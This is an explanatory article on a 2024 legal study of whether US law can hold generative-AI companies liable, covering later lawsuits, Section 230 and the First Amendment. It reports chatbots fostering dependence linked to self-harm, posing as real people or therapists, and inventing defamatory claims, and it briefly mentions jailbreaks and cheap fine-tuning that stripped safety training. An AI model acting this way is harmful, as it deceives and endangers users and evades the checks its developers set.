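# Inyoung Cheong on US Law and the Harms of Generative AI

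## What did Cheong and her co-authors ask, and how did they test it?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request. In *Safeguarding human values*, published in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2024, Inyoung Cheong, Aylin Caliskan and Tadayoshi Kohno asked whether existing US law could hold the companies behind such software responsible when it harms people. They focused mainly on harm without obvious physical injury or financial loss, such as manipulation, prejudice or an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. They analyzed five invented cases, concluded that the law would mostly fail the victims, and proposed new rights, safety regulation and liability rules.

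All three authors then belonged to the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington. Cheong did the legal research. Caliskan studies bias in software that processes language, and Kohno works on computer security, where the team got its procedure for imagining harms. In an earlier draft, the preprint *Is the U.S. Legal System Ready for AI's Challenges to Human Values?* (2023), they recalled that the computer scientists had been struck by the limits of constitutional law, and Cheong by how unpredictably people behave around AI.

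From 2012 to 2016 Cheong was a deputy director at the Korea Communications Commission, South Korea's communications regulator. According to her online CV (Cheong 2026), she wrote more than 200 statements there on how pending bills would affect press freedom, privacy and other rights. She then spent three years at the culture ministry. In 2024 she completed a law doctorate at the University of Washington with the dissertation *Collaborative Approaches to AI Governance* (2024), and Kohno, a computer scientist, chaired her committee. The same year she became a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. As of March 2026 her CV still listed that post, with the dates 2024 to 2026.

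The authors disclosed that Cheong was on unpaid leave from the South Korean government when they wrote the article, and that Kohno sat on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. A federal grant and the Tech Policy Lab, whose funders include Microsoft, paid for the work. If anything, the ties to the foundation and Microsoft would have inclined the authors against their conclusions, because the foundation had urged Congress to be cautious about regulating AI and Microsoft sells AI.

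### Why turn to law?

Developers already try to stop their systems from producing harmful, biased or false output, work they call alignment. In the best-known technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers the raters prefer. Cheong and colleagues gave several reasons not to rely on alignment alone.

One problem with safety training is that users share prompts that get around it, a practice known as jailbreaking. Researchers had also undone the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with a few hostile examples that cost pennies. Another problem is that nobody has settled whose values a model should follow. The ratings might reflect the views of the raters, the developer or the eventual users, and these groups disagree. Cheong and her co-authors pointed to "toxicity filters" that unfairly flagged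 African American language as an example of one group's norms applied to everyone. Ratings, adversarial testing and monitoring are also expensive, and a rival that skips them can offer a faster, cheaper and more entertaining product.

Legal rights can be enforced in court, whereas people who violate a shared value face only disapproval. Cheong and her co-authors wanted the law to set a minimum standard that every company must meet and that better companies could voluntarily exceed. They did not want it to go much further, and wrote that legislators should restrict freedom only when strictly necessary.

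The commercial argument is the most convincing of these. A legal duty applies to all competitors, so a company no longer loses business by being careful. Law does less about jailbreaking, since no statute makes a model harder to trick, although a court can decide who pays when somebody tricks one. Law mostly moves the dispute over whose values count from companies to legislatures and courts. The authors consider this progress because companies aren't accountable to voters. They also concede that countries turn similar values into very different rules. For example, French privacy law lets the state control what parents name a baby, while Americans have used privacy law to justify owning guns.

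### The values at stake

The article covers five values, each with a threat that the authors thought generative AI made worse.

- Autonomy is people's freedom to make decisions and shape their lives by their own beliefs. The authors worried about influence that goes unnoticed. They cited an experiment in which researchers trained an AI writing assistant to favour certain opinions; it affected what users wrote and also what they thought afterwards.
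- Privacy, which the authors pair with dignity, concerns the boundary around a person. Threats to it include leaks of personal data, false claims about real people, and digital copies of someone for sexual use.
- Diversity is about including all groups without demeaning any of them. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completed a sentence about a man's work with a job as a car salesman and the same sentence about a woman with prostitution.
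- Equity here means fair access to the benefits of AI. If only rich school districts can afford good AI teaching tools, the gap between them and poor districts may widen.
- Well-being is both physical and mental. The authors cited a man who killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot about climate change.

These categories are not sharply divided. The preprint put equity and diversity under one heading and fair access under its own. The authors drew the list partly from their workshop and partly from research literature and news reports.

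Cheong and her co-authors left out copyright on purpose. *Envisioning Legal Mitigations for LLM-based Intentional and Unintentional Harms* (Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno, 2023), a short workshop paper that was the first version of the work, explained that legal writing about language models had concentrated on copyright in training data and paid too little attention to intangible harm. The choice is reasonable, but it means their conclusion about US law does not cover copyright, where the victim can point to a piece of property.

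### Some legal basics

Tort law lets a person harmed by another's wrong sue for compensation. It operates after the harm, usually because the victim sues. Cheong and colleagues contrast it with regulation, using air pollution as an example. Congress can create an agency that sets emission standards, or it can give people harmed by pollution a right to sue the polluter.

Product liability is a maker's or seller's legal responsibility for injuries caused by a defective product. A product has a design defect when the danger comes from how the company designed it rather than from a fault in one item. This kind of defect is the most relevant to software because a bad design choice reaches every user.

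Under the state action doctrine, most US constitutional rights bind the government, not private companies. If ChatGPT refuses to write something, the user cannot sue OpenAI for violating a constitutional right to free speech, because the government was not involved.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from restricting free speech, so it gives a user no claim against an AI company. But it may limit the laws that Congress or a state can pass about AI output. In 1997 the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down federal rules against sending indecent material to minors online.

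Section 230 is part of the same 1996 statute as those rules and survived the ruling. Because of it, courts generally do not treat an online service as the publisher of content provided by others. A social network is therefore mostly safe from claims over what its users post, although a newspaper can be liable for what its journalists write.

Section 230 has ended many lawsuits against internet companies over content provided by others, but nobody had settled whether a chatbot's answer counts as such content. Cheong and her co-authors thought it probably does not, and they assumed that Section 230 would not apply in their five cases. This assumption helps the imaginary plaintiffs, so any claim that fails in the analysis fails even without a Section 230 defense.

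### From sticky notes to court claims

Computer security specialists try to anticipate attacks through threat modeling, in which they list what a system is for, who has a stake in it and what could go wrong. Cheong and her co-authors ran a version of this exercise for generative AI with 10 experts in computer security, machine learning, language processing and law. The experts were Cheong, Kohno and eight colleagues. They had to name possible uses of AI, the people each use would affect, the datasets developers would draw on, and the expected effects, under the headings "good," "bad" and "other."

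The authors then sorted the responses into common themes. Cheong and colleagues reported in the preprint that the most common use was helping students with writing, creative work or programming. That probably explains why two of the five scenarios concern educational software.

Cheong drafted the legal side first. She presented candidate scenarios with preliminary research on which laws applied and how a case might end, and her co-authors suggested changes to make the stories more "intriguing and representative." Over several rounds they settled on rules for the scenarios. Each had to threaten particular values and show benefits of AI as well as harms. Some had to end in tangible injury and others in something subtler, like a loss of self-control. The company had to intend harm in some scenarios and cause it by accident in others. The preprint also has a rule against "blatantly egregious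 or simplistic cases," which is slightly at odds with the workshop paper's description of its scenarios as "worst-case."

The five resulting scenarios involve an AI tutor that only rich districts can buy, a free tutor that turns students against LGBTQIA+ people, a writing tool that online communities tune to their own extreme views, and two versions of a service that imitates a user's former partner. The company has good intentions in two scenarios, bad intentions in two, and unclear intentions in one. Two scenarios involve physical danger, but none has a well-meaning company whose product leads to physical injury. That is a notable omission, because the standard defendant in a product liability case is an ordinary manufacturer whose product hurts someone by accident.

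The legal research was conventional. For each scenario the authors:

1. identified the parties and the legal issues;
2. read secondary sources, such as law review articles, through the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis;
3. went to the primary sources, meaning the Constitution, federal laws, some state laws and court decisions;
4. extracted the governing principles;
5. applied those principles to the invented facts.

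At each point they tried to think like a working judge or lawyer and asked which claims would be effective. The workshop paper used law up to May 2023. Three outside legal experts, in internet regulation, privacy and corporation law, each commented once between March and September 2023. Their comments covered topics including what federal and state agencies were already doing and whether Section 230 applied.

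### How far can five invented cases go?

Lawyers routinely reason from hypotheticals, and five may be enough to show that the law has a gap. If a plausible harm has no remedy in any branch of law, there is a gap, however many people the harm affects. Hypotheticals work best where the outcome depends on a rule. For example, a private company isn't a government in either a hypothetical or a real case, so a prediction that a constitutional claim against it would fail carries over quite well to real cases.

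Invented scenarios work much less well when the outcome depends on proof. Establishing whether a chatbot drove a particular person to self-harm requires the messages, the medical history and the testimony, and an invented user has none of these. The authors also decided facts that a real plaintiff would have to prove. They gave the company behind the prejudiced tutor bad intentions, but finding out what a company intended could take years in an actual lawsuit.

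The five cases are also not a sample, so they don't show how often such harms occur or what share of real lawsuits would fail. Cheong and her co-authors deliberately chose values that are hard to quantify, and Cheong had already looked at likely legal outcomes before the scenarios were final. They then found that US law handles hard-to-quantify harms worst. This may well be true, but the way they chose the cases made that result easier to reach.

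The predictions rest heavily on one lawyer's reading, with one round of comments from each outsider. Cheong and her co-authors did not ask a second group of lawyers to assess the same facts independently, which would have shown how much competent people disagree. They rated each type of claim as either "Unlikely" or "Maybe," without giving odds. They acknowledged that bias and subjectivity are inherent in legal analysis, and they wrote in the preprint that their survey was not exhaustive and that in-depth treatment would take a law review article of about 60 pages.

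### Publication history and a citation correction

The workshop paper was for the first workshop on Generative AI and Law, which took place in Honolulu on 29 and 30 July 2023, according to GenLaw's *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*. The conference site lists the poster under a different title, *Anticipating and Mitigating Unsafe and Harmful Outcomes with Generative Language Models*. The workshop paper already included all five scenarios and the main conclusion.

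The authors posted the longer preprint on 30 August 2023 and revised it twice within a week. *AI and Ethics* received the manuscript in December, accepted it in February 2024 and published it on 7 May. The journal article has a much fuller discussion of the limits of alignment and a longer case for regulation. Its ratings of the legal claims match those in the September preprint.

On 4 September 2023, Cheong and her co-authors learned that their first two preprint versions cited publications that did not exist. They checked all 178 citations, and the third version left out two that they could not find. Several others needed clarification. They disclosed this on the project's website and expressed regret, but did not explain how the two citations had got in.

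The journal text has a smaller flaw that could confuse readers. In at least three places it says "Conflict of interest" where the context calls for "disclosure," and in two of those places the preprint's matching sentence supports this reading. One of the errors is in the description of California's deepfake law, which covers sexually explicit material that someone creates or discloses without the depicted person's consent.

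## Could people harmed by AI win in court under existing US law?

Cheong and colleagues rated how likely seven types of legal claim were to succeed in each of their five invented cases. The claims were based on the US Constitution, civil rights laws, privacy laws, deepfake laws, defamation, product liability and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Leaving Section 230 aside, they rated 26 of the 35 combinations of claim and case "Unlikely," nine "Maybe" and none "Likely." The table shows which nine were rated "Maybe."

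| Scenario | Harm | Company's intent | Claims rated "Maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FancyEdu | Only rich school districts can afford an AI tutor | Good | None |
| SecretEdu | An AI tutor breeds hostility to LGBTQIA+ people, and students attack some of them | Bad | Product liability |
| Argumenta | Hostile communities tune a writing tool, which then targets individuals | Good | Defamation, privacy |
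| MemoryMate | A user comes to depend on a replica of an ex-partner and self-harms | Unclear | Product liability, privacy, emotional distress |
| MemoryMate+ | A user has a sexual relationship with the replica, without the ex-partner's knowledge | Bad | Privacy, emotional distress, deepfake laws |

The count of 26 makes the law look weaker than it is. Some combinations could never succeed, such as a deepfake claim over a tutoring program, and a victim needs to win on only one claim. Four of the five scenarios have at least one "Maybe."

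Real lawsuits now provide a check on some of these ratings. Many of the rulings so far are on motions to dismiss, in which a defendant asks the judge to end a lawsuit early. In deciding the motion, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. A plaintiff who survives the motion can collect evidence but still has to prove the case. The defendant can also ask for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial if the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

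### FancyEdu: unequal access to a tutor

In a hypothetical case, an AI tutor called FancyEdu is so expensive that only a couple of public school districts in Washington State can afford it. By 2030, the gap in college admissions and later income between these districts and the others has more than tripled. Students in poorer districts sue the state under the Fourteenth Amendment. They argue that the state has denied them a fundamental right to education and treated them unequally because of their families' wealth.

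The main obstacle is *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1973 (the article says 1974). Taxable property in San Antonio's inner-city districts was worth $5,875 per student, compared with $29,650 in the suburbs. In the inner city, 52% of teachers had only emergency permits, compared with 5% in the suburbs. The Court still upheld the funding system. It held that education's importance does not make it a fundamental right, and that judges should examine discrimination by wealth less strictly than discrimination by race. It also reasoned that the poorer students had not lost their education altogether.

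The prediction that students without FancyEdu would lose seems sound, because they would still have ordinary schooling. Some lower courts have started to recognize a right to basic education or literacy, but Cheong and her co-authors doubted that the right would extend to a specialized tutor. They did not examine Washington's constitution, which makes education the state's "paramount duty." In *McCleary v. State* (2012), Washington's highest court ruled that the state was underfunding its schools. The students therefore have a better argument under state law than under federal law, although *McCleary* was also about basic education.

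This story also doesn't match the ratings, which are about whether the law can hold AI companies accountable. The students sue the state, and FancyEdu's maker has only sold a good product at a high price. Without this scenario, the tally is 19 "Unlikely" and nine "Maybe."

### MemoryMate: dependence on a replica

MemoryMate creates replicas of former partners to help people get over a breakup. Riley becomes obsessed with a replica of an ex, Alex, and withdraws from other relationships. Riley's family asks the company to close the account, but it refuses, citing its contract with Riley. Riley later needs hospital treatment for self-harm.

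Cheong and her co-authors thought Riley had a viable claim that the service was defectively designed, and that the company's refusal to act would strengthen that claim. The closest real case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. He had become attached to chatbots imitating *Game of Thrones* characters. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims proceed.

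The defendants had argued that the app was a service, so product liability did not apply. The judge ruled that the app was a product for Garcia's claims arising from its design, but not for those arising from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had objected to several design choices. The app did not confirm users' ages, offer a way to report problems, or let users exclude indecent content, and its characters imitated human habits such as stuttering.

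The judge also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. Florida law normally makes a defendant responsible for preventing someone's suicide only if the defendant has taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody of her son. The judge relied instead on a broader principle, reasoning that the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control it. Riley's lawyers could use most of this reasoning, and Riley's family had warned the company directly.

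In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's lawsuit and several others, before any court decided whether she could prove her case. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability, as Nolan reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

Causation would probably have been the hardest thing to prove. Cheong and her co-authors wrote that plaintiffs must show there were no "compounding factors" behind the injury, which would be close to impossible for someone who was already depressed. This overstates the burden. California's standard jury instructions, for example, require the defendant's conduct to be a substantial factor in the harm, but not the only cause. Companies will still contest causation. In a case about a California teenager's suicide, OpenAI argued that the boy's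 misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

In the largest test, a judge combined 12 California lawsuits against OpenAI in February 2026 into one proceeding, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The petition to combine them is much like a complaint about MemoryMate. The plaintiffs blamed ChatGPT for remembering intimate details, imitating human empathy, habitually affirming users' emotions and being constantly available, which they said could replace human relationships.

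The group has grown quickly. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more San Francisco suits in October. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated cases by 1 December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

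So "Maybe" is still a fair, if cautious, rating for Riley's product liability claim. The San Francisco cases could also show how courts treat such claims when no one has died. At least three of the original plaintiffs sued on their own behalf over psychological harm, but Cheong and her co-authors thought product liability covered only physical injury.

### SecretEdu: a tutor that teaches prejudice

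SecretEdu is a free, privately funded tutor that nearly every student in town uses. It avoids insulting anyone by name but encourages distrust of LGBTQIA+ people. Some students attack people at a parade and go to jail. Advocacy groups sue the company, alleging that it meant to turn users against LGBTQIA+ people.

A constitutional claim fails under the state action doctrine, because no government funded or endorsed the tutor. Cheong and her co-authors thought civil rights statutes would fail too, for four reasons:

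- SecretEdu is probably not a "public accommodation," a category that mainly covers physical places such as restaurants and inns.
- It is unlikely to count as an educational facility or program under these statutes.
- Even if the company trained it on publicly funded data, the company was not the intended recipient of the funding.
- It does not make decisions about people, such as whom to hire.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, bears on the last of these. Derek Mobley said that employers using Workday's screening software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him pursue the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent and was therefore directly subject to discrimination law. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

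Cheong and her co-authors had broadly predicted this, writing that civil rights law would apply to AI designed to make decisions for employers. But none of their scenarios involves hiring, housing or lending, where these statutes are strongest. The five "Unlikely" ratings for civil rights law are partly a result of which scenarios were chosen, so they are little guide to how the law would apply to AI that screens job applicants or tenants.

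A defamation claim fails because SecretEdu disparages a whole population, and the law traditionally requires a false statement about a specific person or a very small group. In one case, the limit was fewer than 25 people.

The remaining option is product liability, for which Cheong and her co-authors' main precedent involved Snapchat's "Speed Filter," which displayed a user's speed on photos. Plaintiffs alleged that it encouraged dangerous driving and contributed to the deaths and injuries of several teenagers. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court revived a design defect claim that a lower court had dismissed. Cheong and her co-authors also cited a later ruling that Snapchat could reasonably have foreseen the danger.

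The comparison with SecretEdu is weak because SecretEdu is dangerous for the opinions it teaches, while a speed display is dangerous whatever opinions it conveys. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida cited earlier decisions that made this distinction. In one, a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game's expressive ideas were not a product. The advocacy groups could reply that deliberately training a tutor to spread hostility is a design choice. Even so, "Maybe" seems to overstate their chance of winning.

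A California case over whether ChatGPT contributed to Stein-Erik Soelberg killing his mother, Suzanne Adams, may clarify when a company is liable for a user's violence. Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court over his suicide, and in April 2026 a judge refused to pause that suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling addressed whether the two cases overlapped, so it doesn't settle who was to blame.

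### Argumenta: false statements about real people

Argumenta is a writing and translation tool that online communities can tune on their own posts. Some communities' versions produce extreme opinions and harmful content about particular individuals. The victims are insulted and doxxed, meaning that their private information is published.

Because the tool targets individuals, its victims might be able to sue for defamation, but they would have to show that it made false statements of fact. An insult is usually not defamatory, and neither is a person's real home address. Drawing on the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, Cheong and her co-authors argued that a disclaimer would not necessarily protect the company. Volokh had suggested that a company could avoid a finding of negligence by checking outputs against its training data, but they went further and wanted the company to show that it had taken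 all reasonable measures.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in May 2025, a Georgia court was much kinder to the company. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the main parts of the ruling. OpenAI won at summary judgment on three grounds:

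- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. He had seen the disclaimers, knew that ChatGPT made things up, and established within 90 minutes that the claim was false.
- Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, or that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. Public figures must prove such knowledge or recklessness, a standard called actual malice.
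- He admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

Walters had argued that releasing a system known to invent facts was negligent. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness or intent, because any developer who ran a language model would have to pay for every error.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, got further with a lawsuit against Google in Delaware. He sued over 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made between August and October 2025, including false accusations of sexual assault and a fictitious criminal record. In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. Adams explained in *Starbuck v. Google* (2026) that Delaware requires only that a claim could possibly succeed, while federal courts apply a higher standard and require it to be "plausible."

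Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had admitted to spreading falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and to having a bias engineered against people like him. Because the standard is so low, Adams would not rule out, before any evidence, that these admissions were accurate. A chatbot's account of its own design is poor evidence, and the claim may fail once the parties examine Google's records. Starbuck's stronger point is that he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the 22 statements appeared. If the letters identified the falsehoods and the responsible staff ignored them, he could have real evidence of actual malice.

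The two outcomes are compatible. Adams stressed that Walters lost after the parties had gathered evidence, which had not yet happened in Starbuck's case. She declined to consider Google's disclaimers because she did not yet know which users had seen them. She also took no position on whether Starbuck's claims would ultimately be viable. Starbuck dropped an earlier case against Meta, according to Claims Journal.

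"Maybe" therefore still seems the right answer for Argumenta. Its victims would have some advantages over Walters. Private individuals generally need to prove only negligence, and members of a hostile community may be more likely than a skeptical journalist to believe what they read. Victims who complain and get no response would have an even stronger case.

### MemoryMate+: a secret sexual replica

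MemoryMate+ lets Riley have explicit sexual encounters with the replica of Alex. Riley's family tells Alex, who never consented and wants the company to stop.

Cheong and her co-authors considered privacy and deepfake statutes the most promising part of current law. These laws tell companies what they must and must not do, so a victim doesn't have to show how much harm occurred or what caused it. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, for instance, requires informed consent before a company collects a voiceprint or face scan. People whose data a company takes without consent can claim a fixed sum, and they can sue as a group. The main weakness is that a state law may not help someone who lives elsewhere.

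The statutes have other limits. The Illinois law provides $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and the state amended it in August 2024 to count repeated collection of the same person's data only once. A large class action can still be expensive for a company, but Alex alone might receive very little. California's main privacy law covers information about a person's sex life and the contents of messages, but it lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches, so Alex would have to rely on state officials to act on a complaint about the replica. People whose posts Argumenta used without permission would face the same problem.

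California's 2019 deepfake law, as passed, was narrower than the article describes. It applied to a person who both created the sexual material and intentionally disclosed it, and it defined disclosure as making the material available to the public. Only Riley sees the replica, so even this "Maybe" is doubtful.

The article concluded that criminal law offered no remedy for virtual sexual abuse. That is now out of date for published images, because the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. It is less clear whether the Act covers an image shown to one user. The Act does not define "publish," but the ordinary meaning of the word suggests that such an image is not covered. The Act also covers only visual material, not sexual conversation in Alex's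 cloned voice, and it gives victims no right to sue.

A separate part of the Act requires certain online services to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. These include services that regularly make non-consensual intimate images available, a description that might fit MemoryMate+ better than the criminal provision does. Neither provision has been tested on a private replica.

The remaining claim is for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires extreme and outrageous conduct. The article describes Alex's claim as "likely to be effective" in the text but rates it only "Maybe" in the table. The lower rating seems safer in light of *Garcia*. The judge dismissed Garcia's emotional distress claim partly because Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact, and her son's contact with the chatbots was entirely electronic. Alex's claim would fail the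 same test. Garcia's claim also failed because the conduct was aimed at her son and she was not present. Alex might avoid that problem as the person depicted. The law in other states may be more favorable to such claims.

### Negligence and consumer protection

The seven claims that Cheong and her co-authors rated do not include some that succeeded at the first stage in *Garcia*. The judge let Garcia proceed with negligence claims and a claim that the defendants had failed to warn users. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers.

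She could also proceed with a claim under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. She alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that some posed as licensed therapists. Such claims could matter a great deal in cases of manipulation and emotional dependence because they focus on how a company misled its customers. Cheong and her co-authors mentioned the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection work in the article but did not assess such claims for their scenarios, so their conclusion about intangible harm is probably too pessimistic.

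State governments can also bring consumer protection cases, often without proving that a particular customer was injured. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026, with many allegations similar to the states' recently settled claims against Meta.

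## Do Section 230 and the First Amendment protect AI companies?

The ratings in the previous section assume that AI companies cannot use Section 230 as a defense. That is probably right for text that an AI system composes, although the law is not settled. The First Amendment is a harder problem because it could defeat some lawsuits and some of the regulation that Cheong and her co-authors want. Cheong's later work is largely about how to prevent that.

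### Who is the author of a chatbot's answer?

Section 230 protects a service only for information that someone else provided. A company that helps create the information, even in part, is also a content provider and loses the protection for that information. So the outcome depends on how much of an answer comes from the company's system rather than from other people.

Cheong and colleagues argued that the purpose of generative AI is to compose new text. A social network displays users' posts and a search engine points to relevant pages, whereas a language model turns messy data into polished statements, including suggestions and opinions. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it should not protect models like ChatGPT. None of this binds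 a court. Gorsuch was only asking questions, and the Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez* without interpreting Section 230.

Cheong and colleagues also present the argument that Section 230 does protect AI companies. A model learns from other people's text and responds to users' prompts, so its output arguably reflects what others provided. The statute also defines an "interactive computer service" broadly enough to include a chatbot. Courts have applied the protection generously to software that processes other people's words. They protected Google over an automated summary of court cases that contained false accusations of child indecency, and over search suggestions that falsely described a tech activist as a cyber-attacker.

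The article's third example, Baidu's exclusion of material critical of the Chinese Communist Party from its search results, is a poor one. Cheong recounted in an April 2024 draft, *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values*, that the court relied on Baidu's free speech rights.

The broad definition doesn't help AI companies much, because a company can be both an interactive computer service and a content provider. The Google cases help them more, because Google won even though its software had produced something misleading. But Google was working with words that people had already written or typed. When ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against Mark Walters, there was no original author for him to sue.

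Translation, spelling correction and quotation are harder to decide. Cheong and her co-authors thought Section 230 would not protect a system that repeats its training data exactly, because the system still puts the statement in a new context in response to a prompt. That reasoning seems too strong, since a search engine also puts text in a new context when it shows an extract in response to a query. They were less sure about Argumenta, because online communities tune it.

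### Two rulings on Meta's ads

On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California ruled on Section 230 in two cases about scam ads on Facebook. The ads were part of "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which criminals persuade people to buy a cheap stock and then sell their own shares. The law professor Eric Goldman analyzed both rulings in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*.

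In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool, Advantage+ Creative, had written part of the ads. An advertiser might tell the tool to promise huge weekly returns, and it would add wording, images and videos. Judge Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced this material without the scammers' ideas, but he still treated the new language as Meta's creation and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

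In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified ads that falsely showed them endorsing investments. Seeborg granted Meta immunity because the scammers alone had chosen the illegal material, using tools that were neutral as to an ad's content.

*Bouck* helps people suing chatbot companies. If a few lines added to an advertiser's message count as Meta's own content, an answer that a chatbot writes from scratch should count even more clearly as the chatbot company's. Goldman suggested that the ruling could be read to limit Section 230 to output that repeats existing material word for word. However, Seeborg was ruling only on a motion to dismiss, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

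In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court took a different approach to amplification than the one in *Suddeth*. It held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and that Section 230 did not protect them.

Seeborg still dismissed the *Bouck* case on 11 June, under a 1998 federal law that blocks certain state-law suits over false statements connected with buying securities. To get around Section 230, the plaintiffs had argued that Meta helped make the false statements, and that argument brought their case within the 1998 law. In July, another judge in the same district agreed with Seeborg's reasoning in two similar cases.

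Someone harmed by a chatbot may be able to overcome a Section 230 defense by establishing that the words came from the company and not from a user. But doing so makes it easier for the company to claim those words as its own speech, protected by the First Amendment.

### Would users lose anything?

The usual argument for Section 230 is that without it, services would delete lawful posts to avoid being sued. Cheong and colleagues thought this concern mattered much less for generative AI. If a model learned a statement from a Reddit post, its developer could keep the statement out of the model's answers, but the post would still be on Reddit. They concluded that the effect of such suppression on users' freedom of expression was "minimal."

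This is true of the people who wrote the training data, but not of the people who use AI to write. Someone who relies on a chatbot to draft a complaint about a landlord, or to translate an opinion into English, may well lose something if the system refuses to discuss real people. The authors wrote that generative AI helps people express themselves, and suggested that lack of access to it might be a "deprivation of speech." That is hard to reconcile with the view that users would lose almost nothing if AI systems were cautious.

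Liability could also hurt readers. A company that might have to pay for a false statement about a politician has a reason to block true statements too, because it cannot reliably tell them apart. Small developers would probably be the most cautious, since they can least afford a lawsuit. This does not justify full immunity, which newspapers manage without, but the harm to speech is real and its size depends on the liability rule. Making companies pay for every false sentence would lead to far more refusals than making them pay only when they ignore a complaint.

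### Free speech law as a barrier to regulation

Cheong and her co-authors saw the First Amendment as one of the main reasons the United States regulates technology so lightly. Their chief example is *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), in which the Supreme Court ruled against federal rules on indecent material. The Court found the rules too broad and vague, and worried that they would discourage adults from lawful speech. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), it struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. European courts, by contrast, weigh free speech against values such as dignity and privacy, and the EU's Digital Services Act provides for the quick removal of illegal content.

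The article wrongly says that Section 230 shields online services from claims under federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law and rules against knowingly facilitating sex trafficking. The statute lists these as exceptions to its protection. Even if a court gave chatbots full immunity under Section 230, that immunity would not block a copyright suit or a federal prosecution under the Take It Down Act.

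The other mistake is to merge two Supreme Court decisions from 2002:

- *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* struck down a ban on virtual child pornography, meaning images made without real children. The ban was part of the Child Pornography Prevention Act.
- *Ashcroft v. ACLU* was about the Child Online Protection Act, which restricted commercial websites' material that was harmful to minors. The Court sent that case back to a lower court without striking the law down. In 2004 it left in place an order blocking enforcement.

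The article attributes the virtual pornography ruling to the second case and the second law. Cheong's April 2024 draft cites *Free Speech Coalition* correctly.

These errors do not undermine the broader point that the Court has often protected online speech from the government. But *Reno* was about criminal penalties for particular content, which much AI regulation does not impose. A law that requires a company to test its chatbot, or to let a family report a crisis, does not dictate which ideas the chatbot expresses.

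The Court has also become more willing to accept some rules for the internet. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, published by the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that this and other recent rulings significantly weaken AI companies' free speech defense, especially against child safety rules. He also thought chatbots deserve less protection than social media because they respond to individual users and are not public squares.

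### Is a chatbot's answer anyone's speech?

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge rejected the company's free speech argument, but only for now (Payne, 2025, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*). Legal scholars disagree about what the eventual answer should be.

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in the *Washington University Law Review*, argued that AI output is not protected speech because nobody communicates through it. He was responding to scholars who thought that it must be somebody's speech, either the programmers' or the AI's own. He was concerned about safety, because laws against AI-assisted bioterrorism or cyberattacks have to limit what AI systems can output, and courts might strike down those laws if they treated the output like a newspaper article. Salib accepted that some weaker protection would remain.

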